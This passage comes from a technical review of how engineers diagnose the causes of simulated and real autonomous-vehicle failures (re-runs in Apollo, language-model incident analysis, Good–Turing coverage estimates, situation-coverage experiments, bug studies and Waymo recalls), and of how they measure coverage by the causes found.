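The result of a re-run can depend on the replacement value. In one type of accident, Apollo's yield distance setting was 5 and it failed to give way to a vehicle turning left. Raising the setting to 10 did not prevent the collision, but lowering it to 2 did. An engineer who tried only the higher value would have wrongly ruled out this setting as a cause.

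A setting can pass the but-for test without being the defect. In another accident, a large truck skidded while turning on a wet road, and Apollo drove into it. ROCAS found that widening a safety buffer from 0.1 to 1.0 prevented the collision. This result led Feng and colleagues to the right part of the code, and by reading it they found the defect: Apollo's code treated the truck as pointing along its path, but the skid had turned it to a different angle. Using the truck's real angle also prevented the collision without widening the buffer, which could make the car stop unnecessarily elsewhere.

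### Replacing a module's output with the truth

In *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing*, Wan, Huai and colleagues (2024) look for the module that caused a violation by replacing a module's messages with correct ones. They can't just remove the messages, because the next module needs them. The simulator has data on where every object is and where it will go, so it can supply perfect perception, prediction and localisation (the car's estimate of its own position). For perfect control, the simulator moves the car exactly along the planned path.

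Nobody has a perfect planner to substitute, so the method finds planning faults by elimination. It first replaces the output of all the other modules at once. If the violation still happens, the method attributes it to planning. Otherwise, it replaces one module at a time until the violation disappears.

For modules other than planning, the method then looks for the last message from which correct output onward would still have prevented the violation. A test of one or two minutes contains 600 to 1,200 outputs per module, but each re-run halves the range to search, so finding the message takes only about ten re-runs. For planning, the method picks the first planned path that breaks a driving rule.

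Wan and colleagues tested the method on eight real Apollo bugs and on faults they injected into Apollo's modules. It identified the correct module every time and the correct message in all but one case. The real bugs are a weak test of module-level accuracy because seven of the eight were in planning, so always choosing planning would have been right seven times. The injected faults are a better test because they cover all five modules, but Wan and colleagues designed them. A search through 9,711 merged code changes in Apollo's repository yielded only six of the real bugs, because few of the changes explained how to reproduce the bug. The other two came from an earlier testing tool.

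The analysis took 2 to 4 minutes for the real planning bugs and 17 minutes for the perception bug. Wan and colleagues estimate that an experienced researcher often needs half a day or a day to understand one run. In one case, they also compared the code that ran in a failed planning step with the code that ran in a successful one, which narrowed about 400,000 lines to 53. Those lines included the check that made the car stop for two obstacles outside its lane. The cause was the setting for the sideways distance from obstacles, which ROCAS also identified for a similar unnecessary stop.

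The method assumes that only one module is at fault. Wan and colleagues argue that two independent faults should rarely coincide, because Waymo's cars drove up to 18,000 miles without a disengagement (a handover to the human driver). This argument is weaker for crashes found by guided search. In the cut-in, searching for the lowest margin leads to short gaps under a low sun, where either late detection or weak braking can cause the crash on its own.

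In the crash at 12 m with a low sun, perfect perception would cut the reaction time to 0.5 s, but the car would still crash. The method would therefore attribute the crash to planning, and the engineer would not learn that detection was also late. Under the same rule, a crash that no car could avoid would also count as a planning failure, so testers should remove invalid failures first.

Re-runs of the same scenario also differ slightly, so the method can't always replace exactly the same message. It matches messages by the car's position, speed and acceleration instead. Wan and colleagues suspect this caused the one wrong answer, in which the reported message was less than a second away from the faulty one.

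### Diagnosis from a recording alone

When a driverless mining truck stops at a customer's site, the only evidence may be a brief ticket and several gigabytes of recordings. In *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses*, Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues (2026) use language models to diagnose such incidents at Volvo Autonomous Solutions without reconstructing or re-running them. Ordinary programs first extract unusual signals and events, which a language model condenses into a timeline. Several language-model agents then separately examine the timeline, the recording and the code, and propose causes. Only one agent is given the cause suggested in the ticket, so a wrong suggestion does not mislead the others.

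Seegers and colleagues tested the system on 12 past incidents with known fixes and compared it with a single agent using the same model and tools. The table shows the number of incidents in which at least one of the top three hypotheses pointed to the right place in the code.

| | Several analysts | Single agent |
|---|---|---|
| Correct module | 11 of 12 | 9 of 12 |
| Correct file | 10 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
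| Correct function | 6 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| Median cost per incident | $8.69 | $0.94 |

A difference of two incidents could easily come from chance. Explanations were also harder to judge than locations. Two engineers who knew the fixes rated the hypotheses produced by the system that used several analysts. One engineer accepted at least one of the top three hypotheses in 9 incidents, and the other did so in 4. In three incidents, the system pointed to a file or module that the real fix had changed, but neither engineer accepted any of its explanations.

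In one incident, a truck sometimes stopped at the edge of a ramp and sometimes drove onto it. The person who reported it blamed the speed control, and all three of the single agent's hypotheses followed this suggestion. The software searched for dangerous terrain only below a certain speed, and the truck had briefly exceeded that speed, which switched the search off. One analyst who had not seen the suggestion found this cause, but the system ranked the hypothesis only third, partly because it gives more weight to hypotheses that several analysts reach independently.

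Re-running the incident with the terrain search kept on could have tested this explanation by showing whether the truck still drove onto the ramp edge. Without that test, the evidence is that the explanation fits the recording, the code and the eventual fix. A new incident has no known fix to compare an explanation with. As future work, Seegers and colleagues suggest generating scenarios from each hypothesis and running them in simulation.

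The same limit applies to Ma and colleagues' diagnoses from video. They also prompt the model for a confidence score, such as 0.8, but the model does not change the scene, so the score reflects only its confidence in an interpretation.

*ReplayRCA* (2026) uses re-runs to test a language model's diagnoses of failures in software agents rather than vehicles. The model reads the record of a failed task, writes a diagnosis, and names one step and the action the agent should have taken there. The evaluation restores the exact state before that step, executes the new action, and lets the agent continue by itself. It repeats this several times, and the score is the share of re-runs in which the agent completes the task.

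A high score is good evidence that the new action would have made the task succeed, but the written diagnosis could still be wrong. In the cut-in at 16 m with a low sun, a model might attribute the failure to worn brakes and propose harder braking. The re-run would succeed even though the brakes were working normally and the actual cause was that the sensors reacted late.

An intervention establishes the narrow but testable claim that a specific change prevents a specific failure in the simulator used. A language model's explanation can cover more, including missing functions that no existing setting controls, but it remains a hypothesis until someone tests it. Reading a recording can take less work than a long search, so it makes sense to use language models to choose which changes to test first.

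### Costs, levels of detail and end-to-end networks

Re-running every failure can take a long time. Testing ten suspected elements singly and in pairs takes 55 re-runs per crash. For 200 crashes at a minute per run, that is more than a week on one machine, even with deterministic replay. Testing only a few crashes from each group of similar recordings is faster but can miss a cause.

It is often better to choose a possible repair and re-run all the failures with it. Zhong and colleagues did this when they re-ran 182 earlier errors with their improved fusion method. Testing two repairs, separately and together, on 200 crashes takes 600 runs, or ten hours at one minute per run. This approach requires a good guess about what to repair, which can come from analyzing a few crashes in detail.

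The answer also depends on which elements the engineer considers. Apollo classified a car moving at 0.98 m/s as stationary because the speed was below its threshold of 0.99 m/s. Raising the car's speed to 1.2 m/s prevented the crash, and so did lowering the threshold to 0.5 m/s. Both were causes, but Apollo's developers control only the threshold. It is usually best to look for causes among the elements someone can repair, then read the code around them, as Feng and colleagues did with the skidding truck.

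End-to-end networks are harder to diagnose because they have no separate perception or planning module to replace. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that for these networks, ROCAS can find only the object that triggered the accident. Engineers can still change the input, for example by raising the sun or removing a vehicle.

In *Attention Is Not Relevance*, Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026) used this approach on PlanT 2.0, a planning network that receives a list of surrounding objects. They removed one object at a time and measured how the planned speed and path changed. Because listing the objects in a different order could also change the plan, they counted an object as relevant only if removing it changed the speed by more than 2 m/s or moved the path by more than 1.5 m on average.

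They compared the results with the network's attention weights in more than 80,000 simulated scenes. Attention weights measure how strongly a network draws on each part of its input, and many researchers use them to explain its decisions. The weights worked well on straight roads with one lane in each direction but were less accurate on multi-lane roads and at junctions, where they missed some objects that affected the plan and highlighted others that had little or no effect. This is a reason to re-test diagnoses that start from attention, such as those in SPHINX.

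Removing one object at a time can miss causes when two objects would each be enough to trigger the same decision. If two stopped vehicles stand close together in the lane, the car may brake for either one, so removing one may barely change the plan. The method also measures changes in the plan at a single moment, without checking whether a crash disappears. It identifies what the network reacted to, but not what is wrong inside the network. Retraining may prevent the crash, but it can change millions of weights at once, so a successful re-run would not isolate the fault.

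## Measuring coverage by causes found

Once engineers know the cause of each failure, they can count the causes their tests have found, but that count is hard to interpret without some idea of how many remain. Coverage is the share of a stated set that the tests have reached, and it depends heavily on which set the tester chooses.

### The same failures, five scores

Suppose an engineer hides 40 faults in a car's driving software, so that the number of causes is known. A colleague runs random highway scenarios with five parameters until 200 have failed, then traces each failure to one of the faults.

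| What the tester counts | Size of the set | Reached by the 200 failures | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bands of single parameters, ten for each | 50 | 49 | 98% |
| Situations (the 24 critical highway scenarios in ISO 34502) | 24 | 21 | 88% |
| Failure regions | 20 | 9 | 45% |
| Causes | 40 | 12 | 30% |
| Combinations of parameter bands | 100,000 | at most 200 | at most 0.2% |

The first and last rows use the same parameters. Each failure falls into five bands, one per parameter, so each of the 50 bands receives 20 failures on average. But each failure occupies only one of the 100,000 combinations of bands. A claim of "high parameter coverage" is therefore unclear unless it specifies the set being covered.

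Situation coverage is much higher than cause coverage because one fault can act in many situations. A car that brakes too weakly may hit both a vehicle that cuts in and one that slows down ahead. A single situation can also hide several faults if the tester marks it as covered after the first failure. Failure regions don't match causes either, as the L-shaped region in the cut-in example showed.

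In a real project, nobody knows the total number of failure regions or causes. To calculate their coverage distance, Sorokin and colleagues mapped failures over just three parameters, which took a grid of 15,625 simulations. Causes can't be laid out on a grid, so a tester has to use the failures already found to estimate how many causes remain.

### Discovery curves and the next new cause

In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) borrows methods for this from ecology. An ecologist who collects insects in a rainforest will catch common species many times and miss many rare ones. Böhme treats each test as a captured insect and the behaviour it reveals as the insect's species. For a set of failures, the cause can serve as the species.

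A discovery curve plots the number of different causes against the number of failures examined. In the invented example, the first 50 failures might reveal eight causes, the next 50 two more, and the last 100 another two. The curve is flattening, and the Good–Turing estimate measures how flat it has become. If f₁ is the number of causes seen exactly once and n is the number of failures, then

chance that the next failure has a new cause ≈ f₁/n.

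If three of the 12 causes found in 200 failures appeared only once, the chance that the next failure has a new cause is about 3/200, or 1.5%. This estimate comes from treating each of the 200 failures in turn as the next one. Its cause is new only if none of the other 199 shares it, which is true of three of the 200.

At this rate, the tester needs about 67 more failures on average to find a new cause. If 7.7% of random runs fail, as in the cut-in, that means about 870 runs. The estimate is rough because so few causes have been seen exactly once. The true chance that the next failure has a new cause could plausibly be 0.5% or 4%.

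In the example, 28 of the 40 faults are still hidden, but together they may produce only about 1.5% of failures. This may be acceptable if the remaining failures are scrapes, but not if one is a fatal collision at full speed.

Böhme also uses a formula called Chao1 to estimate the total number of species. With S species found so far and f₂ of them seen exactly twice,

estimated total = S + ((n − 1)/n) × f₁²/(2f₂).

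If one cause appeared twice, the estimate is 12 + 4.5 = 16.5 causes, far below the true 40. Very rare causes seldom appear in a sample of 200, so the estimate is safer to read as a lower bound.

Böhme's main example is a week-long run of the fuzzer AFL on an image-processing library, in which each path through the code counted as a species. After 24 hours, AFL had found about 5,100 paths. The formula estimated that this was 98% of the total, which implies about 5,200 paths. By the end of the week, AFL had found 5,392. The error was small, but AFL had tried about 125 million inputs by the end of the first day, which provided far more data than a tester would have from 200 diagnosed crashes.

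These estimates also depend on correct diagnosis. If a program splits one common cause into 20 groups with one failure each, the Good–Turing estimate rises from 1.5% to 11.5%. If it merges the three rare causes into larger groups, the estimate falls to zero. Ecologists have the same problem. Böhme cites a study in which experts judging whether two pictures showed the same bumblebee species were right only 60% of the time.

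One crash can also have several causes. Suppose the three causes seen once all appeared in the same crash. The Good–Turing formula still gives 3/200, but this is now the expected number of new causes per failure. Only one of the 200 failures contained causes seen nowhere else, so the chance that the next failure will reveal a new cause is about 1/200. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, count the tests that contain at least one species seen in no other test. When they tested eight programs with unguided fuzzing, the median absolute error of this method was about a fifth of the Good–Turing error.

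### Why guided search breaks the estimate

The Good–Turing estimate assumes that the failures are independent draws from one fixed distribution. This distribution need not match real road conditions. If a tester favours short gaps throughout, for example, the estimate applies to failures under that distribution. A guided search violates the assumption because it changes its distribution as it learns.

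Suppose the search takes the three failures whose causes appeared only once and generates one child scenario from each. The children fail for the same reasons as their parents. There are now 203 failures and no cause that appears only once, so the estimated chance of finding a new cause is zero, although the engineer has learned nothing about the other 28 faults. A search that rewards novelty may make the estimate too high, because it avoids repeats and so finds many causes only once.

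The chance of a discovery can also jump. AFL keeps inputs that reach new code and mutates them, so one lucky input can let it reach a whole new section of the program. In Böhme's example, the number of paths seemed to be levelling off at about 3,000, but it began to climb steeply shortly before the sixth hour. A forecast made ten minutes into the run was that 71.7% of program statements would have been reached five minutes later, but the actual figure was 83.3%. In a driving search, the first crash under a low sun could have a similar effect, because scenarios mutated from it would expose other faults that occur only under a low sun.

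Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* that estimators designed for unguided fuzzing substantially underestimate the remaining risk when feedback guides the tests. An engineer who trusts these estimators may stop the fuzzer when it still needs to run orders of magnitude longer.

Existing corrections for adaptive sampling are imprecise. Lee and Böhme compared three of them in 24-hour guided runs on the same eight programs. One typically underestimated the chance of discovery by a factor of about 2,600. The other two typically overestimated it by factors of about 70 and 33. Overestimates are safer, but these were too large to be much help in deciding when to stop. The experiments measured the discovery of new code, so the errors could be larger or smaller for causes of driving failures.

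**A random hold-out sample** avoids the problem. After the guided search, the tester draws new scenarios from a fixed distribution without using the search results, diagnoses the failures, and counts those whose cause the search missed. Suppose the search found 30 of the 40 faults, and four of 200 random failures come from the other ten. Then about 2% of failures under this distribution have a cause the search missed, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.5% to 5%. The search tests need not be independent of one another, because the estimate is calculated only from the random sample.

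The drawback of this check is that it can take too many runs. Collecting 200 random failures takes about 2,600 runs when 7.7% of scenarios fail, but 200 million when one in a million fails, or 380 years on one machine at one minute per run. The check is therefore least practical for the rare failures that make guided search attractive.

Böhme suggests a check that takes less effort: making a forecast during testing and comparing it with what happens next. An estimate of 1.5% predicts about three failures with new causes in the next 200. If there are ten, the estimate was probably too low. A correct forecast is weaker evidence, since the rate of new causes may still jump later.

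### Does covering more situations find more faults?

Testers could instead try to cover as many situations as possible and hope that this reveals the causes of failures. Researchers at the University of York tested this idea by planting faults in simulated cars.

Hawkins and Alexander (2019), in *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car*, built a simple road network in which a car had to reach a target without hitting parked or moving vehicles. They described each map by three distances, such as the one from the car's start to the target, and divided each distance into six levels, which gave 216 cells. The coverage method generated random maps but simulated only those that fell in an empty cell. Random testing simulated every map it generated and had the same computing time. Both methods ran each simulated map seven times, once with each of seven planted faults.

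| Average over five repetitions | Coverage method | Random testing |
|---|---|---|
| Cells reached | about 80% | 36% |
| Planted faults found, out of 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Faults found per map | 5.05 | 4.50 |
| Share of maps that exposed all seven | about 27% | about 20% |

The coverage method reached more than twice as many cells but found no additional faults. In further tests with different amounts of coverage, the link between coverage and the share of runs that found a fault was weak (r² = 0.17).

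The experiment left little room for the coverage method to outperform random testing. Hawkins and Alexander had planted 20 faults but used only seven that were easy to trigger, and random testing found all seven. They needed obvious faults because about a third of runs ended in an accident even with no planted fault. Some accidents may therefore have been counted as detections of a fault that did not cause them. The coverage method did better on two faults that appeared only during overtaking. The share of runs that exposed each one was 16 percentage points higher than with random testing, probably because the coverage method's maps required longer journeys.

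In *Intersection focused Situation Coverage-based Verification and Validation Framework for Autonomous Vehicles*, Tahir and Alexander (2021) moved to the CARLA simulator. A car with one camera met another vehicle at a T-junction, in one of 12 combinations of routes. Eight other scenario settings, such as fog and road friction, had six levels each. The coverage method counted how often it had used each route combination and each level, then favoured the least used. The researchers planted three faults, one at a time, in the car's settings for when to make an emergency stop.

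| Planted fault | Failures in 100 random runs | Failures in 100 coverage runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 30 |
| Car ignores detections below 95% confidence | 69 | 58 |
| Car ignores vehicles outside the centre of the image | 54 | 51 |
| Car ignores vehicles until they are extremely close | 40 | 37 |

Random testing produced more failures with every fault. However, even the largest difference, 69 against 58, would arise by chance about one time in ten if the runs were independent. Both methods exposed all three faults, so they would tie on a count of causes.

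Proma and Alexander (2023), in *Systematic Situation Coverage versus Random Situation Coverage for Safety Testing*, suspected that these faults were too easy to find. They repeated the experiment with smaller changes to the same settings, such as a confidence limit of 80% instead of 95%, and expected the coverage method to do better, but it again showed no advantage. With the third fault, it produced only 27 failures, fewer than with no fault. Since the fault made the car brake later, this suggests that chance variation was larger than the effect they wanted to measure.

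The design may also explain the result. All three faults affected the car's settings in every situation, so a tester did not need a rare situation to expose them. Even if a fault had appeared in only one of the 12 route combinations, 100 random runs would have had only about a 1 in 6,000 chance of missing that combination. For a fault that needed one route combination and one level of fog, the chance of a miss would have risen to 25%. But the coverage method balanced each setting separately, so it did not specifically target such pairs. The routes and settings form about 20 million combinations, and neither method could test more than 100 of them.

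The coverage method did give more reliable failure rates for individual situations. Tahir and Alexander point out that it tests each route combination about equally often, whereas random testing may try a combination only a few times and produce a failure rate of 100%. However, these experiments do not show that the coverage method finds more causes.

### What rules and standards count

The 24 critical highway scenarios in ISO 34502 are situations, so a developer can cover all of them without grouping any failures by cause. UN Regulation 157's ban on foreseeable and preventable collisions sets a standard for the car's behaviour but doesn't specify how many situations or causes the tests must cover.

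ISO 21448 is closer to the idea of causes because it covers hazards from the limitations of a system working as designed, such as a camera's poor performance when facing a low sun. Tahir and Alexander considered the 2019 version a poor fit for highly automated vehicles because it relied on a human driver to take over in an emergency. They describe UL 4600, which does not assume a human driver, as guidance for building a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe) rather than as a prescriptive test. A developer using cause coverage in a safety case would have to justify both how failures were grouped and the estimate of the causes not yet found.

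In August 2026, China published a mandatory standard for automated driving, GB 44721-2026, which takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to *对话图灵奖得主希发基思* (肖, 2026), an interview with the computer scientist Joseph Sifakis.

### Sifakis's objection and the statistical reply

Sifakis, who won the Turing Award in 2007, argues in the interview that the robotaxi industry has no scientific method for proving its cars safe because it lacks a coverage criterion. Engineers need one to show that their tests include every possible dangerous situation. In his view, the theory for this is mature for traditional software, but nobody has established it for self-driving cars.

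Sifakis also rejects a claim by an American company, which 肖 does not name, that it drove 10 to 11 billion simulated miles without an accident. He considers simulated miles meaningless unless the company links them to real driving and states the weather, road conditions and vehicle configuration. Sifakis has an interest in the debate because in June 2026 he became chief scientific adviser to the AI centre of Cao Cao Mobility, a Chinese ride-hailing company with its own robotaxi plans.

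Böhme argued years earlier, in work on ordinary software, that even full branch coverage gives no confidence that a program is correct, because faults can remain in code that the tests have already executed. He also cites several studies in which code coverage was a poor guide to how well automatically generated tests found faults. If he is right, Sifakis's model of a mature theory is weaker than it sounds. Statistical testing requires less, since it estimates how likely the next test is to reveal something new without a list of everything that could go wrong.

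This reply depends on how the simulated miles were sampled. If 10 billion crash-free miles met the conditions of the 3/n rule, the rule would put the crash rate below 3 in 10 billion miles. Human drivers in the Michigan records crash about 10,000 times as often. But the bound would not apply to real roads if the simulated miles came from easier conditions, so a statistician should, like Sifakis, demand a link to real driving.

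They still differ on dangers that the simulated traffic leaves out. A coverage criterion that included the weather would at least have shown that Feng and colleagues' simulations omitted it. However, the criterion would also have to assume that one test can represent many similar ones, and most of the eight open autopilots that Sifakis helped to test violated assumptions of this kind.

The number of combinations is another obstacle. Sifakis estimates that a self-driving car performs about 15 manoeuvres, which engineers can verify one at a time, but says they must then verify the combinations, which is harder. Fifteen manoeuvres give 225 possible sequences of two and 3,375 of three, and varying the speed, the gap or the sunlight adds more cases.

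## What deployed vehicles and their faults show

Most of the causes described so far came from simulated failures or faults that researchers planted. Evidence from real projects is also available, because developers of open-source driving systems publish their bug fixes and companies in the United States report recalls and crashes of automated vehicles to the regulator.

### What developers had to fix

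In *A Comprehensive Study of Autonomous Vehicle Bugs*, Garcia, Feng and colleagues (2020) classified 499 bugs in Apollo and Autoware. They collected the code changes that developers had accepted by July 2019 and searched the titles and tags for words such as "fix", "error" and "fault", which gave 766 candidates. Two researchers examined each candidate separately and then settled disagreements. The 499 bugs include duplicates, where several reported issues share the same code change, cause, symptom and component. Without duplicates, Autoware's total would fall from 256 to 211.

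The researchers sorted the bugs into 13 root causes and 20 symptoms. Eight of the symptoms, such as wrong speeds, poor lane-keeping and faulty stops, directly affect driving. The last column shows the sum of the researchers' counts for these eight.

| Root cause | All bugs | Bugs that affected driving |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect algorithm | 139 | 70 |
| Incorrect configuration | 136 | 5 |
| Incorrect documentation | 49 | 0 |
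| Wrong value assigned to a variable | 47 | 17 |
| Incorrect condition logic | 30 | 17 |
| Incorrect numerical calculation | 29 | 14 |
| Missing condition check | 20 | 9 |
| Misuse of memory | 15 | 1 |
| Incorrect data structure | 10 | 5 |
| Four other causes | 24 | 2 |
| Total | 499 | 140 |

Algorithm and configuration bugs each make up more than a quarter of the total. "Configuration" here means the files that developers use to build and install the software, not driving settings like the thresholds that ROCAS changed. Of the 136 configuration bugs, 79 kept the software from building or installing properly. A scenario search can't find these bugs because it needs software that runs.

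The bugs' symptoms allow a rough estimate of how many a scenario search would expose, though Garcia and colleagues did not test this. A search is most likely to expose the 140 driving bugs, 28% of the total. It might also trigger some of the 113 bugs that crashed the software, froze it or caused other logic errors. If it found all 253, it would expose about half of the 499 bugs.

Planning contained 90 of the 140 driving bugs. Perception had 83 bugs overall, but only 12 of them were driving bugs. A simulator that gives the software the true positions of objects could therefore expose most of the driving bugs in this set. But the set probably understates perception failures. A neural network that misses a vehicle against a low sun may contain no coding mistake, and developers may retrain it without recording a bug fix.

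Another study, summarised in *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing*, classified 235 bugs in openpilot, with a separate category for neural-network models. The largest category, at 31%, was bugs in the software's interface with particular car models. Planning and control bugs made up 26%. A simulator that replaces the car's electronics could miss many of the interface bugs.

Fixing an algorithm bug in Apollo or Autoware took 104 lines of code on average. Changing one setting in a counterfactual re-run may still prevent the failure, but that change will rarely be enough to fix the bug.

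*A Comprehensive Study of Bug-Fix Patterns in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Huai and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to 1,331 fixes made by November 2023. It added two categories of root cause, one for errors in syntax, naming and typing and one for problems with software dependencies. It included only fixes that changed a single file, so it may leave out many of the larger algorithm repairs.

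### Flooded roads and closed lanes

Bug fixes rarely show what happened on the road, but the recall reports that companies file with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) contain some of this information.

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi came to a flooded stretch of road in San Antonio, according to Transport Topics. The speed limit was 40 mph. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and drove on. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because their software could respond the same way on other higher-speed roads.

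As an interim remedy, Waymo used weather restrictions and map changes to keep its cars away from places and times with a higher risk of such flooding. The cars therefore encounter flooding less often, but they respond to it in the same way. Waymo was still working on a final remedy when it filed the report, and NHTSA required it to describe that remedy in an amended version.

A second recall, in June, covered 3,871 vehicles that could drive on freeways without a driver. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists two sets of events. In April, six Waymo cars in Phoenix failed to recognise signs for closed ramps and drove past them into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane and entered lanes with active construction. Waymo attributes the Bay Area events to software that gave too much priority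 to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

After the Phoenix events, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars noticed and responded to closures. It restricted freeway driving again after the Bay Area events a month later. Waymo described the remedy only in general terms in the version of the recall report that NHTSA received on 17 June. The 2 July version lists changes that improve recognition of construction zones, give them higher priority over other hazards, and slow the car when it may be in one. All the vehicles had the new software by 29 June.

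Waymo left the field for the cause blank on both recall forms, so the reasons given here come from its descriptions of the defects and events. Waymo also doesn't state in these reports what it had simulated, with its world model or by other means, so it's unclear from the recalls whether a scenario search had missed these faults.

In an earlier recall, Waymo cars that had stopped, or were stopping, for a school bus with flashing red lights could move off before the bus had turned off its lights or retracted its stop arm, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). An oracle that only checks whether the car stops would miss this fault. To catch it, the oracle must check that the car stays stopped while the lights are flashing, a requirement that signal temporal logic can express.

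### One outcome from different faults

A hypothetical decision rule shows how either of the faults in the construction-zone recall could send a car into a closed lane. Suppose there is a hazard in the car's own lane, and staying there carries a penalty of 40 points. Entering a closed lane also carries a penalty, which the car multiplies by its estimated probability that the next lane is closed. The car changes lanes if the result is below 40. Neither the rule nor the figures describe Waymo's software.

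The table shows three cars, each re-run with better recognition (a 95% estimate), a higher penalty (100 points) or both.

| Fault | Estimate | Penalty | Original result | Better recognition | Higher penalty | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor recognition | 20% | 100 | 20, enters | 95, stays out | 20, enters | 95, stays out |
| Wrong priorities | 95% | 30 | 28.5, enters | 28.5, enters | 95, stays out | 95, stays out |
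| Both | 20% | 30 | 6, enters | 28.5, enters | 20, enters | 95, stays out |

All three cars may follow the same path between the same cones, so a program that groups failures by their sequence of events would put them together. Re-running each failure with one change at a time separates the first two cars. The third car has both faults and stays out of the coned area only when the engineer corrects both. Fremont and colleagues saw a similar mix of causes within one scenario on their test track.

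Waymo's remedy changes both what its cars recognize and what they prioritize. If the cars now stay out of construction zones, that would be evidence that the combined remedy works, but it wouldn't show which fault caused each earlier event.

### Scenarios built from crash records

A search can also start from field records. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (Zhou, 2025) began with 143 crashes from a Chinese database, each between two passenger cars. Zhou estimated the cars' speeds from video and reconstructed their movements before impact. The study then focused on rear-end crashes, the most common type, and had Apollo drive the rear car.

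The scenario's four parameters were the speeds of the two cars, the gap between them, and how hard the front car braked. A grid of values gave 60,480 scenarios. All took place on a dry, straight road without traffic signals, in clear weather and daylight, with nothing blocking the view. Each of these conditions was the most common in its category, but if they were independent, only about one crash in ten would have had all six. Zhou also removed outliers from the crash data, which left average braking of at most 1.85 m/s² for the front car, so the scenarios contain no emergency stops.

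Zhou's method is based on simulated annealing. It changes one parameter of the current scenario by a random amount, then runs an untested scenario close to the result. If the new run has a lower minimum time to collision, the search continues from there. If the time is longer by Δ, the search still moves there with probability

e^(−Δ/T),

where T is called the temperature. For Δ = 0.5 s, the probability is 61% at T = 1 but less than 1% at T = 0.1. The temperature starts high, so the search can leave a local minimum, and then falls until the method resets it.

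Zhou compared this method with random sampling, a genetic algorithm and a simpler version of the method that lacks the procedure for picking nearby scenarios. In the table, a known crash scenario is one in which at least one of the four methods produced a crash.

| Method | Tests that ended in a crash | Known crash scenarios found |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou's full method | 23.0% | 96.8% |
| Simpler version | 13.6% | 78.1% |
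| Genetic algorithm | 13.5% | 77.3% |
| Random sampling | 4.4% | 25.1% |

The full method produced crashes about five times as often as random sampling. It also seems to have found most of the failures. If 4.4% of the grid's scenarios end in a crash, there are about 2,640 crash scenarios, and the full method found about 2,530 of them. In the parking experiment, by contrast, NSGA-II's failures clustered together. Zhou's method never repeats a scenario, which pushes it into untested parts of the region, and it had enough tests to cover 18% of the grid.

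Zhou states that each method in the comparison ran 11,000 tests, but the published percentages imply about 15,000 for each of the three baselines. For example, 11,000 random tests without repeats would cover 18% of the crash scenarios, not the reported 25%. Extra tests would help the baselines find more crash scenarios, but could lower the crash rates of the two guided baselines as they ran out of new crashes. Zhou reports no repetitions of the experiment and does not group the crashes by cause, so all 2,530 crashes could come from a single weakness in Apollo.

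In *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records*, Parashar and Fan (2026) used a wider variety of crashes. They started with 2,295 NHTSA records of crashes involving automated vehicles, removed 384 whose written descriptions were redacted, and kept only crashes in which both parties were going straight or turning left or right, which were easy to simulate. This left 235 crashes, including 214 at intersections and 9 in work zones.

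A clustering algorithm sorted the 235 crashes into 20 groups by road type, movements, work zones and description text. For each group, the language model GPT-5.2 rewrote a crash description and turned it into a simulator scenario. If the first run did not end in a collision, the model adjusted the scenario once to bring the vehicles closer together. The system under test was a simple car-following policy rather than a full driving system.

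Four of the 20 scenarios ended in a collision on the first run. The adjustment reduced the smallest gap in 14 of the other 16, by 15% to 94%. All four collision scenarios included a work zone, which the language model had added by mistake in one of them. Parashar and Fan observed that the policy often hit cones because it reacted less to small obstacles than to vehicles.

The study had no random baseline, so its results don't show whether scenarios based on crash records lead to more failures than random ones would. Some of its scenarios are also only loosely based on real crashes, because the language model changed details to suit the simulator and made up a plausible crash for one group whose records contained no useful description.

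### What field records leave out

Field records contain only the faults that someone noticed and reported. Garcia and colleagues counted 100 driving bugs in Apollo and 40 in Autoware, but they warn that Apollo's developers may have looked harder for them. In the construction-zone report, Waymo mentions "other events" that it took into account but doesn't describe.

The recalls also involve few events. Waymo describes one event on a flooded road and 13 in construction zones, with no collisions or injuries. The 13 events don't give a failure rate, because the report doesn't include how often the cars encountered a closed lane or ramp. Waymo lists the share of recalled vehicles with the defect as 100%, since they all ran the affected software, but the defect had an effect only when a car encountered the conditions that triggered it.

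Field events can be near-copies of one another, like the results of a guided search. Five of the six Phoenix events happened on one day, and all seven Bay Area events also happened on one day. If several cars encountered the same closure, their failures were not independent, and the 13 events may provide little more information about causes than two or three would.

The software and its use also change. The June update replaced the software the cars were running when they entered the construction zones, so earlier miles can't establish the new version's failure rate. The flood restrictions changed where and when the cars drove, so fewer flood events afterwards could just mean that the cars met fewer floods.

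Even a well-documented event can be hard to diagnose. Seegers and colleagues report that the time noted on a ticket at Volvo's mining sites may be several minutes after the fault began, while their automated analysis needs to narrow the fault's timing down to within a few seconds.

Field records also provide no random baseline. Passengers, routes and company restrictions determine which situations a fleet encounters, so those situations are not a random sample from a known distribution. The records can show that a fault exists, but not whether guided search would have found it sooner than random sampling.

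### Comparing the causes

Field and simulation results agree most clearly that many failures come from what the software decides to do, rather than from what it fails to detect. In San Antonio, the car detected the water but drove on. Nearly two-thirds of the driving bugs in Garcia and colleagues' study were in planning, as were seven of the eight real bugs that Wan and colleagues diagnosed by re-running failures. Both studies drew on Apollo's repository, so they are not fully independent.

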